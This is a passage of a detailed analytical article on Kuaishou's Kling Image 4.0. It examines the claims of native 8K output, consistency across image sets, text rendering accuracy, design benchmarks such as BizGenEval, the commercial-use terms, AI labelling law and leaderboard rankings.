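A user can start by checking the dimensions of the file and then shrinking a copy to half its width and height. Enlarging that copy again and subtracting it from the original shows how much detail the 8K file has beyond 4K:

extra detail = average of |original pixel − restored pixel|

The test works best on hair, fabric or leaves, because a clear sky has little fine detail at any resolution. If the difference is close to zero, the file is probably a simple enlargement. A large difference is harder to interpret, since super-resolution also adds fine texture.

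A better test uses small details that are clearly right or wrong. The prompt could ask for a wide street scene in which a distant sign carries a particular sentence, or a shelf of clocks that all show ten past ten. The user would generate twenty pictures at 8K and twenty at 4K, and enlarge the 4K ones with a good upscaler. Someone who doesn't know which pictures are which would count the correct letters and clock hands. A letter 8 pixels high at 4K would be 16 pixels high at 8K, so a native 8K model could draw it more accurately.

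If the 8K pictures won clearly, customers would have a good reason to use the setting. The result wouldn't prove how Kling generates them, because a cascade might do equally well. Generation time isn't conclusive either. L2P-III generated its pictures natively and needed only 12 seconds more at 8K than at 4K, so a short wait for 8K wouldn't prove that Kling upscales.

### Was Kling the first?

Kling's claim to be first is slightly looser in Chinese than in English. The wording in 杨's report, 业内率先, can also mean that Kling is ahead of the rest of the industry.

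Some earlier and competing products reach 8K only by upscaling, so they don't contradict the claim. Story321's undated sales page, *AI High Resolution Image Generator*, advertises 8K pictures, but the tool generates them at up to 4096 × 4096 pixels and then enlarges them to 8192. Other recent commercial models stop at 4K. Black Forest Labs set that maximum for FLUX 3 Image in October 2026, according to IT之家's *生图AI模型FLUX 3 Image发布* (2026), and MiniMax promotes H3-Image on the speed of its 4K output.

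In research, *UltraImageGen* generated 8K pictures in October 2025, more than a year before Kling's launch, and would meet Kling's own definition of native. *PixVerve* followed in May 2026 with models trained at 8192 × 8192 and then 10,240 × 10,240, so it also meets the stricter definition, although the quality was uneven.

Kling therefore wasn't the first to generate native 8K images. It may well be the first company to sell the feature, since no earlier commercial offer is known. But there are many image services, and many of them publish few technical details, so an earlier one could easily have gone unnoticed. Being first to sell it also depends on Kling's 8K output being native, and the only evidence for that so far is the company's own word.

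## How does one request produce ten images that belong together?

A set of images is harder to generate than a single picture because some things must stay the same while others change. In a storyboard, the heroine needs the same face, coat and drawing style in every frame, even as the camera moves closer, the angle shifts and the story advances. Developers use the term "subject consistency" for keeping those features the same.

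Many image generators return several pictures for one prompt, but these are usually variations, each drawn independently from the same distribution, p(x | prompt). Someone who asks for a woman in a red coat at a station gets ten different women in ten red coats and picks the best. With a set, the user needs all ten, so the pictures have to fit each other as well as the prompt. The model therefore has to draw them from a joint distribution, p(x₁, …, x₁₀ | prompt), where each x is a whole picture instead of a token.

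*Why Settle for One?* (2025), which introduced this task to researchers as "Text-to-ImageSet" generation, divides consistency into identity, style and logic. Identity means that people and objects keep their size, colour and shape. Style covers the palette and the type of illustration. Logic covers cause and effect, so a vase that breaks in the third picture shouldn't be whole in the fourth. Character designs depend mostly on identity, whereas a step-by-step drawing lesson depends on logic.

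### What Kling says the model does

According to the press release on LiveNews.co.nz, Image 4.0 interprets the whole brief and plans the set before varying the framing, camera angles and content. 杨, drawing on the Chinese announcement, writes that the model identifies the kind of job the user has in mind and applies "director", "e-commerce design" or "presenter" thinking. These marketing terms describe three different plans. A storyboard plan divides the story into shots, varies their distance from the subject and sets the pace. A product plan assigns angles and selling points to the pictures. A presentation plan arranges the pages and decides which information is most prominent.

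Suppose a company uploads a photograph of a kettle. A storyboard might begin with a wide view of a kitchen, move to a hand on the handle and end on a close-up of steam. A product set might show the spout, lid and base, each with one selling point. A presentation might need a title page, a chart and a price list with matching margins and headings. The kettle must look the same in all three sets, but only the storyboard has to tell a story.

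### What changed since Image 3.0 Omni

Kling already offered image sets in February 2026. Kling AI's *Kling IMAGE 3.0 Omni User Guide* (2026) describes an "Image Series Mode" that users switched on before generating. They could choose the number of pictures or select "Auto" to have the model set it, with a minimum of two. Two outside vendors' pages, MindStudio's *what is kling image 03* and Async's *Kling O3 Image*, put the maximum at nine. Kling AI explains elsewhere that only the Omni version had this mode, not plain Image 3.0.

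Users could start a series from text, one picture or several. In one example from the guide, the user supplies a single image and asks the model to predict the next part of the story in six frames. Another prompt lists all six shots of a car commercial, including a woman checking her watch at a villa and a couple facing each other beside the car. Users could also apply one change, such as a new aspect ratio, to a whole batch.

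| | Image 3.0 Omni | Image 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images in a set | 2 to 9 | up to 10 |
| Storyboards | yes | yes |
| Product and brand sets | yes | yes, with planned angles and selling points |
| Presentations | not among the guide's listed uses | yes, with planned page structure |

Going from nine images to ten is a small change. The more important claims are that Image 4.0 adapts its plan to the job and keeps subjects and scenes more consistent, but it's hard to tell how large either improvement is. In August, Kling AI had already promised that characters and environments would "remain identical" across a 3.0 Omni series, and that the model could keep a face consistent from any angle, even in groups of three or more people. If that were literally true, Image 4.0 could hardly improve on it. A fair comparison would give both models the same briefs, but nobody seems to have published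 one.

### How researchers keep a set consistent

Kuaishou hasn't disclosed how Kling does this. The main methods in published systems are sharing information between the images, using reference images, and writing a plan first. Many systems combine all three.

In AutoT2IS, the system in *Why Settle for One?*, a language model first splits the request into a description of each picture and a list of requirements for the whole set. For the kettle, the descriptions might include "the lid, seen from above", while the shared list would include "brushed steel with a black handle". A diffusion model then generates the pictures in 20 steps. For the first two, it works on each picture separately, which is enough to give each one its own content. It then places the unfinished pictures side by side in a grid, and for the remaining 18 it can use a picture's own description, the shared requirements and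 the patches of all the other pictures to generate each patch. If the handle starts to curve differently in two pictures, the model has the information it needs to make them match.

This takes a lot of computation as the set grows, so for more than five pictures AutoT2IS uses a sliding window, in which new pictures depend on a group of earlier ones. *Match-and-Fuse* (2025), which transforms an existing set of images into a new one, works on pairs of pictures, and ten pictures can form 45 pairs. It generates each pair on a shared canvas, where diffusion models tend to make matching objects look alike, and combines the results across the whole set.

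An autoregressive model can share information between pictures by keeping finished ones in its sequence. Each picture of the kettle can then use the earlier ones but not the later ones. Kling's unified architecture would allow this approach, although its software could also generate the pictures separately from a common plan. The sequence would be long. If each token covers 16 × 16 pixels, ten 1024 × 1024 pictures need 40,960 tokens, and ten 8K pictures in 16:9 format need about 1.3 million. It is unclear whether users can request all ten at 8K.

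Reference images help with details that are hard to put into words. *CANVAS* (2026), a storyboard system built on a Google image model, generates a standard portrait of each character if the user hasn't supplied one, and uses the portraits as references for every shot. *DreamShot* (2026) also works from reference images, but builds on a video model, which has already learned how people and places look from one moment to the next. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation* (2026) carries a record of each character's appearance from frame to frame and automatically selects among the generated frames. That selection could improve a set without changing the underlying model, but it requires generating extra images that are then discarded.

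Places need as much attention as people. If a film cuts from a living room to a close-up of a face and back, the sofa should still be under the window. *CANVAS* introduces a set of test stories in which locations disappear and return many shots later. Changes in camera angle are also difficult, because an image generator with only a text prompt has to guess what the back of the sofa looks like each time. *StoryBlender* (2026) turns generated pictures into three-dimensional models, so that a new camera angle shows the same object from another side.

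### How to measure consistency

The most common automatic measure uses a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar pictures should get similar lists. For two embeddings a and b, the usual score is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The background can distort the score, since two different women on the same beach may score higher than the same woman pictured once on a beach and once in an office. *Infinite-Story* (2025) therefore replaces the backgrounds with random noise before comparing subjects. It also combines consistency with a score for following the prompt. Otherwise, a model could get full marks by returning the same picture ten times.

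Consistency within the set is also different from faithfulness to a reference. If a user uploads a portrait and the model draws the same wrong face in all ten pictures, the set is consistent but useless. *StoryBlender* measures the two separately and also checks whether each shot has the right number of characters.

*Why Settle for One?* tests a wider range of requirements with a benchmark of 596 requests in 26 categories. For each request, a language model writes yes-or-no questions about identity, style and logic, and a second model answers them for pairs of pictures. The score is based on the probability of "yes", so it runs from 0 to 1.

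When Google's Gemini wrote the prompts and FLUX.1 drew each picture without information from the others, the images scored about 0.79 for following the prompts but only 0.25 for identity. AutoT2IS, using the same FLUX model, raised identity to 0.36, while prompt-following fell to about 0.74. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.40 for identity and about 0.68 for prompt-following. The two seem to trade off because the easiest way to keep a character the same is to change less than the user asked for. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though, since combining GPT-4o with AutoT2IS raised identity to 0.44 and prompt-following to about 0.76, both higher than GPT-4o alone. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern is more informative than the exact scores.

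*DramaChain Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from human judges. The team, mostly from Tencent, ran 60 episodes of short drama through an automated production process. Seven image models generated the keyframes, the still images that a video model later turns into shots. Three annotators scored each result out of 5, with 3.0 as the line between usable work and work that needs redoing.

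| What the annotators judged | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Single keyframes, overall | 3.21 |
| All keyframes of an episode, overall | 2.74 |
| Style across the episode | 3.22 |
| Fit between subjects and scenes | 2.80 |
| Characters across the episode | 2.59 |
| Scenes across the episode | 2.42 |

On average, the individual pictures were usable but the sets were not. Style was the most consistent across a set. Characters were less consistent, and scenes even less so, mainly because the layout, furniture and lighting changed between shots. Newer models may do better. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 4.00 for whole episodes, but that score came only from an automatic judge, which tended to rate these sets 0.57 points higher than people did.

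The benchmark tested no Kling image model, and it gave the models a prepared storyboard instead of asking for a whole set in one request, so its scores don't predict Kling's. They do suggest checking whether faces and, above all, places stay consistent across Kling's sets.

### The storyboard and landscape tests

毕 asked Image 4.0 for three sets of ten images. The first was a suspense comic called *Midnight Train*. A young woman waits alone in an underground station late at night and picks up a red ticket. When the last train arrives, she sees herself, ten years older, standing in the carriage. The images told a clear story and moved between distant views, closer shots and close-ups. The woman's clothes and general appearance stayed fairly consistent.

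This story is an unusually hard test of whether the model can preserve a character's identity, because the older woman must be visibly changed but still recognisable as the same person. 毕 doesn't discuss whether the model managed it. Readers can't easily judge the faces either, because the article combines the set into one image of 1,080 × 816 pixels, which leaves fewer than 90,000 pixels for each frame if all ten are there.

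The second set followed a young programmer working overtime whose mind wanders to the seaside, snowy mountains, a desert and outer space, before a message about a bug pops up on his computer. The model arranged the scenes to follow the synopsis, varied the pace and made each place distinct, but some shots looked plastic. Because the setting was meant to change, the set mainly tested whether the man looked the same throughout.

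For the third set, 毕 wanted a documentary-style series on a single valley in Xinjiang, in north-western China, from dawn to dusk. The light changed from cold morning tones to a bright midday and a deepening blue evening, and the views included aerial shots, distant landscapes and details. 毕 found the photographic style fairly uniform. That is a good result for style and lighting, but the article includes no check of whether the same ridges and slopes reappear from different angles, and images of ten similar valleys could look just as coherent at first sight.

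雷峰网's tester uploaded a still from the film *Portrait of a Lady on Fire* and asked for a sequence in which two women meet again by the sea and burn an unsent letter. The first picture was a wide view of the women on the coast. In the second, one handed the other an envelope. The third showed the envelope in close-up, and the fourth showed a woman's face as she looked down at the letter. The bonfire from the uploaded image appeared in the fifth, and the last showed the women on either side of the flames. Dark clothes, a gloomy coast, blue dusk and warm firelight connected the pictures.

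The order of the shots therefore made sense without the user specifying it. However, the faces changed slightly from shot to shot, and some actions didn't lead naturally into the next. These are failures of identity and logic. The style was largely successful, and this pattern broadly matches the human scores in *DramaChain Bench*.

How much the faults matter depends on the job. 雷峰网 treats the result as a first draft for discussion. It mentions the director Martin Scorsese, who has drawn storyboards for about 70 years and can now use an image model to show colleagues what he has in mind. A film crew can understand a storyboard even if a character's nose changes shape, but an advertiser who publishes all ten pictures would have to correct the nose.

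### The chance that all ten are good

The press release says that planning a set together reduces the need to generate and adjust each picture. Whether it saves much work depends on how often the whole set is usable. If each picture is acceptable with probability p, and the results are independent, then:

probability that all ten are acceptable = p¹⁰

At p = 0.95 this is about 60%, and at p = 0.90 about 35%. The table also shows the average number of pictures a user would have to generate to get ten good ones, either by repeating the whole set until every picture is acceptable or by replacing only the bad ones.

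| Chance that each picture is acceptable | All ten acceptable | Pictures needed if repeating the set | Pictures needed if replacing bad ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 90% | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 28.7 | 11.1 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 93.1 | 12.5 |

These figures are only illustrative, since Kling's actual success rate is unknown. Pictures in a planned set also probably don't succeed or fail independently, because they share a plan. If the plan mistakenly gives the kettle a wooden handle, the handle may be wrong in all ten pictures.

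Suppose that four in five plans are good and give each picture a 0.99 chance of being acceptable, while one in five is poor and gives each picture a 0.79 chance. The average is still 0.95, but all ten pictures are now acceptable about 74% of the time instead of 60%, because the bad pictures are concentrated in fewer sets. A user who gets a poor plan has about two bad pictures on average, and may do better to rewrite the prompt than to repair them.

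Errors can also spread from one picture to the next. *How Long Can Unified Multimodal Models Generate Images Reliably?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a unified model called BAGEL on sequences of 40 pictures. Quality held up reasonably well at first but collapsed after about 20. The number of pictures mattered more than the number of tokens. At around 150,000 tokens, quality was still good in a sequence of 17 large pictures but had collapsed in one of 30 smaller pictures.

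The team attributes the collapse to irrelevant earlier pictures, since each new one can draw attention away from the picture that matters. In a controlled test with one useful picture among the earlier ones, its share of the attention given to those pictures fell from about 50% to 4% as the researchers added distracting images. The model then copied wrong details into new pictures. When the researchers removed less relevant pictures from its context, the model could generate more than 40 without the collapse. Kling's limit of ten is well below the point where BAGEL failed, but Kling's model may behave differently. A mistake in the second picture can also still affect the eight that follow.

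Replacing a single picture is cheap according to the table, but the replacement has to match the nine that remain. Suppose the fourth frame of a storyboard gives the heroine a red scarf, and she wears it until the end. The user dislikes her pose and regenerates that frame. If the model sees only the prompt and the first three frames, it may give her a blue scarf or none at all, and the new picture can be excellent on its own but wrong for the story. To replace it properly, the model would have to use the pictures on both sides:

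p(picture₄ | prompt, pictures 1–3, pictures 5–10)

Kling hasn't explained whether Image 4.0 does this when a user regenerates one picture. Uploading the neighbouring frames as references might have a similar effect. MindStudio and Async report that the 3.0 Omni model accepted up to ten references. For a small fault, editing the existing picture is safer than generating a new one, because the scarf is already there.

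## Can it produce finished designs with less rework?

A poster or product page is finished when the client can publish it without asking for more changes. The words must be correct, the layout must present them in a sensible order, the claims about the product must be true, and the client must have permission to publish the result. Someone must also be able to change a price or date later without starting again. A generated image can look finished without meeting all these requirements.

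Kling's tools help with most of them, but each leaves work for the customer.

| What the client needs | What Image 4.0 offers | What the customer still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct words | up to 2,000 characters of text | proofread the picture |
| Sound layout | control over text placement, long product pages | check order, alignment and emphasis |
| The brand's own look | 70+ fonts, 110+ colour gradings, reference images | compare with the brand's real fonts and colours |
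| True product facts | room for a full specification in the prompt | check every claim against the product |
| Easy changes | text edits, separate layers for text and images | check that nothing else has changed |
| Permission to publish | commercial rights for paying members | clear the rights in uploaded material, add labels |

The font controls are one of the clearer advances on Image 3.0. Users of that model had to describe decorative lettering in the prompt, which 雷峰网 found workable but hard to control. They can now pick a font from a list or upload a picture of the lettering they want. But an uploaded picture only guides the style. The model presumably still draws each letter itself, so a company with its own typeface may get close but not identical letters. Brand colours raise the same problem, because LiveNews.co.nz's copy of the press release mentions reference images and instructions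 but no way to set an exact colour value.

The listed languages are English, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Portuguese, and simplified and traditional Chinese. French, German, Arabic and Hindi are missing, so an exporter may have to add text in those languages with another program. The published tests were mostly in Chinese with a little English, and there is hardly any evidence about the other languages.

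### How much text fits in a picture

杨 gives the text limit as 2,000 字. The word usually means Chinese characters, which each hold several times as much content as an English letter, so the limit is enough for a complete product description with instructions in Chinese.

Chinese characters are also harder to draw. English has 52 capital and small letters, each made of a few strokes, whereas a Chinese newspaper uses roughly 3,000 characters, some with more than 20 strokes. 未 ("not yet") and 末 ("end") differ only in which of two horizontal strokes is longer. One misdrawn stroke can turn one character into another, and a proofreader who looks only for malformed characters will miss the error.

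Resolution affects how much text fits in a picture and how much detail each character gets. If each character is 32 pixels wide and high, and the lines are 48 pixels apart, 2,000 characters need 2,000 × 32 × 48 ≈ 3.1 million pixels. That is 73% of a 2048 × 2048 picture but only 9% of an 8K television frame. If one token covers 16 × 16 pixels, as in the earlier examples, the model has four tokens for each character. At 8K, a designer could double the width and height of the characters, giving the model 16 tokens for each, and the text would still fill only 37% of the frame. For posters with a lot of small print, this room for larger characters may be a better reason to use 8K than the size of the paper. The press release doesn't specify whether the 2,000-character limit applies at every resolution.

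### The chance of a page without mistakes

A model that gets almost every character right can still make mistakes on most long pages. At 99.9% accuracy per character, a page of 2,000 characters averages two errors (2,000 × 0.001). If errors are independent, only about 13.5% of such pages have none (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135). The table shows the chance of an error-free text at three levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy per character | Headline of 20 characters | Article of 400 characters | Page of 2,000 characters |
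| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 82% | 1.8% | almost zero |
| 99.9% | 98% | 67% | 13.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 96% | 82% |

A model with 99.9% accuracy would therefore look nearly perfect in a demonstration of short headlines. A model could make only about one mistake per 39,000 characters if it were to produce a flawless 2,000-character page 95% of the time.

As with image sets, real errors probably cluster, here in rare characters and small print. More pages would then be free of errors, but the pages that do have errors would have more of them.

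How much work an error causes depends on how the customer can fix it. At 99.9% accuracy, regenerating the whole page until every character is right would take 7.4 attempts on average, and someone might have to read nearly 15,000 characters. If the customer can correct the two wrong characters without changing anything else, one full reading and a quick second look are enough.

Conventional layout software avoids this problem because it stores words as text. A designer who pastes an approved paragraph into Adobe InDesign can choose the wrong font or cut off a line, but the program won't replace one character with another. An image generator might, so someone has to proofread the picture even if the client has approved the wording.

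### What the poster tests showed

毕 asked for a technology magazine poster about people and machines working together, with a cream, cobalt blue and orange-red palette, a giant title, an illustration of an office and about 400 Chinese characters of body text. The model put the title, text and illustration in separate areas, with a clear order of importance and matching colours, although 毕 thought the layout lacked some design flair.

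The text was less reliable, but 毕 didn't count the wrong characters in the dense passages. Two errors in 400 characters, for example, would mean 99.5% accuracy. At that rate, a page that used Kling's full character allowance would have about ten errors.

Posters with less text did better. 毕 uploaded photographs of trainers, a watch and a laptop and got three advertisements in clearly different styles, with colours, composition and lettering adapted to each product. 毕 thought the products blended naturally with their backgrounds, but didn't mention whether small details, such as the stitching on the trainers, matched the photographs. Another poster, for an imaginary exhibition called *听见颜色* ("Hearing Colour"), showed sound as a huge orange-red glass sculpture and included exhibition details in Chinese and English.

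雷峰网 made a poster from the four-character idiom 画地为牢, which means confining oneself within a circle drawn on the ground. The tester considered the result almost good enough to publish. In a poster for a summer camping event, the model worked the lettering into the scenery, and the tester thought it could be used after being checked and adjusted a little. These results are encouraging for event posters and social media images that rely on a few large words, but they provide little evidence about pages with hundreds of small characters.

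### Product pages and invented facts

A product page needs accurate content as well as accurate spelling. Kling made up the brand, the origin and the instructions on the page for the 5-yuan sweet potato. It called the brand "ROOTS" and gave it a slogan about a crisp skin and a golden, flowing centre.

Each invented detail needs a different check. The farm or supplier has to confirm the origin. Someone who knows the product should write or approve the storage and reheating instructions, because they can affect food safety. The name needs a trademark search; a Canadian clothing company is already called Roots.

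A shop can reduce the risk by putting every fact in the prompt and telling the model to add no others. It still has to check the finished page against its own specification, because the model may add facts anyway or copy a figure wrongly. The small print on the sweet potato page is also less clear, which is a serious weakness for a shop because small print often contains ingredients, warnings and conditions of sale.

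毕's prompt for a laptop page was longer, asking for a main picture, selling points, close-ups, scenes of the laptop in use and a table of specifications. The model divided the content into clear areas and kept the style fairly consistent down the page. 毕 doesn't report checking the specifications against those of the real laptop, and a wrong battery life would look just as convincing as a correct one.

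### Can users change one thing and keep the rest?

Small edits gave the best results. 雷峰网 changed the wording of a poster, and the rest stayed intact. 毕 replaced the font and some of the words on a finished poster and found both changes quite accurate. Image 3.0 could already redo part of a picture, but Image 4.0 gives users finer control by letting them select the existing words. This is useful because headlines, dates and prices often change late.

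Edits that affect the whole picture are harder to judge. 毕 gave the model a wedding photograph of a bride, a groom and five guests and asked for different artistic styles and backlighting, with everyone's appearance, clothes and position unchanged. The model preserved the main composition and the relationships between the people. In another test, it replaced a green screen behind an actor with a city at night and with *Jurassic Park*, and kept the actor's main movements and look. Neither result rules out smaller changes, such as a slightly different nose, which a couple would notice in their wedding photograph.

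Customers can check a small edit by subtracting the old picture from the new one. Outside the edited area, the difference should be close to zero. If it isn't, someone has to proofread the whole design again.

The separate layers for text and images could save more work, but how much depends on whether the text is editable. If it is, a shop can correct a mistake exactly and replace the Spanish version with a French one by retyping the words. If the text layer holds only a picture of the words, the shop can move or hide them but needs the model to redraw them for any correction. Kuaishou promises easier revisions, but its press release doesn't specify which kind of layer users get. It also doesn't mention exporting layered files to programs such as Photoshop, which many agencies would need.

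### What BizGenEval measures

Microsoft Research and three Chinese universities have built a much larger test of commercial design, which Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *BizGenEval*, published in March. The test covers slides, web pages, posters, charts and scientific figures. For each type, it measures four abilities:

- layout, meaning the position and order of elements
- attributes, such as the colour, shape, icon and number of objects
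- text, from short titles to paragraphs and tables
- knowledge, such as a correct chemical equation that the prompt doesn't supply

The five document types and four abilities combine into 20 tasks, with 20 prompts each. The team began with 1,819 real designs and kept 300 as the basis for prompts about layout, attributes and text. Another 100 prompts test knowledge. One prompt specifies a row of exactly seven pink tiles, each with a particular icon.

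Every picture has its own list of ten easy and ten hard yes-or-no questions, 8,000 in all. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, answers them, and the score for each group of ten is:

score = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × number of errors)

A picture with two errors in ten therefore scores 60%, and one with five or more scores zero. This scoring is harsher than a simple percentage but closer to commercial practice, where a client is unlikely to accept a poster that meets only half the brief.

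The table gives the scores on the hard questions for the four best models, and for HunyuanImage 3.0, the unified model from Tencent.

| Model | Layout | Attributes | Text | Knowledge | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano Banana Pro | 72.2 | 65.6 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 76.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 68.4 | 57.4 | 83.4 | 64.6 | 68.5 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 67.6 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 41.8 | 48.8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 51.6 | 25.8 | 40.4 | 26.0 | 35.9 |
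| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 27.8 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

Even Nano Banana Pro failed an average of at least 1.2 of the ten hard checks per picture. It scored 93.7 on the easy questions, so its pictures usually had the right general structure but got details wrong. In one example, three models had to put each panel's label strictly inside the top-left corner of its frame, and none did.

For most of the 26 models, text was a bigger problem than layout or attributes. On the hard questions, only three scored higher for text than for layout, and 21 scored 12.6 or less for text. Li and colleagues identify layout and attributes as the persistent weak points, but that is true mainly of the two Nano Banana models, which handle text very well. Attributes were a more general weakness, as no model scored higher for them than for layout. Kling made mistakes of this kind in its astronaut image, putting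 the badge on the wrong arm and adding too many drops of water.

Charts and scientific figures were also difficult. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 42.0 for posters but 28.2 for charts. When a chart needed markers with the values 14, 13, 12, 11 and 12, it labelled every marker 12. A company that uses Kling's image sets for presentations should therefore check the numbers in every chart.

Good results on other tests don't guarantee good designs. Qwen-Image beat GPT-Image-1.0 by 0.87 to 0.84 on GenEval, which tests objects and positions, but scored only 2.8 on the hard part of BizGenEval, where GPT-Image-1.0 scored 11.2. DeepLearning.AI reported that GLM-Image was better than its competitors at text, but the model scored 4.4 for easy text and 0.2 for hard text. Claims about text rendering can therefore depend heavily on how long and complicated the text is.

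Google makes both the judge and the two winning models, so the judge could be biased towards them. On a sample of questions, the judge's answers matched those of people with experience in visual design or data interpretation 90.9% of the time, compared with 84.2% for GPT-5.2. This makes strong favouritism less likely.

### Has anyone scored Kling?

Li and colleagues tested no Kling model and finished months before Image 4.0 existed. The project's developer page, Microsoft's *BizGenEval* (2026), lists GPT-Image-2 as an April addition, bringing the total to 27 models. 雷峰网 uses the benchmark to introduce its own test but gives no score for Kling, and none appears to have been published since.

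The scores in the table are also old for this field. GPT-Image-1.0 scored 8.6 for hard text and GPT-Image-1.5 scored 40.4, so scores can improve a lot between versions. Kling could score well above or below any of the models listed.

Microsoft has released the prompts, questions and code, so anyone with access to Kling's API could fairly easily test it by generating the 400 pictures and having Gemini mark them. The result would cover layout and text but not editing, fonts or layers. The example prompts in the paper are in English, so a Chinese shop would also want to test Kling on its own product pages.

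*ServImage* (2026), a benchmark based on real commercial imaging jobs, is a closer match to the client's decision. *ServImage* describes a model, trained on pictures that people had assessed, that predicts with 82% accuracy whether a person would pay for an image. How impressive that is depends on how often people pay. If they rejected 75% of the pictures, always predicting rejection would be 75% accurate. No ServImage score for Kling Image 4.0 is known either.

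### How much work does it save?

According to the summary of Laguilles's article, the model helps people make production-ready pictures "with less reworking". Neither the article nor the press release includes a measurement of the work saved, and no independent measurement has been found.

The saving also depends on how often a draft fails. Suppose a designer normally takes three hours to make a product page. With Kling, the brief takes 20 minutes, checking takes 40 and corrections take an hour, which saves an hour. If the check shows that a draft is unusable, the designer has lost an hour and must still spend the original three. If this happens with one draft in three, the average saving falls to 20 minutes per page, and if it happens with half of them, there is no saving.

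A small shop without a designer might otherwise use a plain photograph and a typed description. 雷峰网 expects such shops to benefit directly, since they can get pictures, text and a layout from one request. An agency with templates and approved text has less to gain from the finished page than from quick drafts that help a client choose a direction. It could then rebuild the chosen design with ordinary text.

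A useful trial would give designers the same 20 jobs with and without Kling, and record the total time and number of corrections before a client accepted each design. The total should include time spent on discarded drafts, which is easy to leave out.

### Permission to use the pictures commercially

Two sets of terms cover a shop's commercial use of generated pictures. Both are dated 21 April 2026, so they may have changed since the launch. Kling AI's general *Terms of Service* (2026) forbids commercial use without written permission. Its *Terms of Paid Service* (2026) lets paying members use the pictures for any commercial purpose except developing or offering products that compete with Kling. The paid terms take priority if the two conflict, so members have commercial rights and other users generally don't.

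Anyone can buy credits, the units that pay for each generation, but Kling lists commercial rights as a benefit of membership, so buying credits alone may not be enough. The paid terms also forbid using credits for non-personal purposes "such as for profit". This clause may be aimed at people who resell credits, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise of commercial use. Members receive their benefits while their membership is valid, and it is unclear whether a shop that cancels can keep using its old posters. A business with a large campaign should ask Kling for a written answer, and API customers should check their own contract.

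Kling's permission doesn't cover other people's rights. Users must have the rights to everything they upload, including reference pictures of fonts. Kling AI doesn't guarantee that the output is free of infringement, and users must cover the company's costs if their content leads to a claim. 毕's picture of a game character in Bruce Lee's yellow and black suit was a reasonable test, but an advertiser would need to consider the rights in the game and in Lee's likeness before publishing it.

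Kling also treats uploaded content as non-confidential and can use uploads and results to promote its services and train its models. Users can withdraw this permission by email, but a company shouldn't upload photographs of a secret product and rely on withdrawing permission later. In a shared team workspace, the pictures belong to the team's owner by default, so a freelancer should agree on ownership before joining a client's team.

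### Labels for generated pictures

Kling's terms require non-members to keep its watermark on their pictures but allow members to remove it. Removing it doesn't cancel any duty to label the picture under national or EU law.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act imposes transparency duties on companies that provide AI systems and on those that use them professionally (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). Providers must mark generated pictures in a form that software can detect. Systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had four more months to comply, but later models had to mark their output from the first day (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Image 4.0 came out in November. Even if regulators treated it as part of an older Kling service, the extra time ended on 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,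 whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

That duty falls on Kling, but a shop could accidentally destroy a mark by taking a screenshot or removing a file's metadata. Most people also lack access to the detectors that read these marks, as Ball points out, so the shop may not be able to tell whether a mark is still there.

If a picture is a deepfake, the shop may have its own duty to disclose that it is AI-generated. The AI Act's definition of a deepfake includes realistic pictures of existing objects and places that viewers could mistake for authentic ones. A realistic generated image of a real hotel's lobby would probably need a visible disclosure, but an obviously drawn poster probably would not.

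China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A provider can supply a picture without the visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. People who post generated content online have to declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or hide the labels. The accompanying national standard requires the lettering on a picture to be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side. On a product page 1,080 pixels wide, that is 54 pixels, so the designer has to leave room for the label.

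## How does it compare with other image generators?

Kling's main evidence that Image 4.0 can compete with the best models is its reported sixth place on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. According to Laguilles, Kling says this puts the model ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and Meta's Muse Image. 杨 adds that it came third for UI/UX design (images of app screens, websites and other user interfaces).

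The English press release from Kling AI (2026) also mentions the third place, but describes the overall result only as "a leading position". It calls the ranked model "Kling Image 4.0 Preview". Kling hasn't explained how, if at all, the Preview differs from the version customers use. If Kling changed the model before launch, customers could get better or worse pictures than the voters saw.

### What sixth place would mean

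No rating for Image 4.0 was found. A snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* from about September 2026, before the launch, shows the competition Kling faced. The table lists the top seven of the leaderboard's 165 models and four others. Prices are for 1024 × 1024 pixel images at each model's default settings.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating | Votes | Price per 1,000 images |
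| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) | OpenAI | 1195 ± 9 | 13,645 | $210.70 |
| 2 | GPT Image 2.5 Flare (max) | OpenAI | 1189 ± 9 | 13,000 | $210.70 |
| 3 | GPT Image 2 (high) | OpenAI | 1171 ± 9 | 15,249 | $211.00 |
| 4 | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 1153 ± 11 | 6,357 | $60.00 |
| 5 | MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | 1148 ± 10 | 8,564 | $38.90 |
| 6 | Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1124 ± 8 | 17,890 | $67.00 |
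| 7 | Muse Image | Meta | 1112 ± 10 | 7,777 | $10.00 |
| 14 | Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | Alibaba | 1088 ± 10 | 6,215 | $40.00 |
| 15 | Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | 1079 ± 8 | 12,828 | $90.00 |
| 18 | Qwen-Image-2.1 | Alibaba | 1035 ± 10 | 5,213 | no API |
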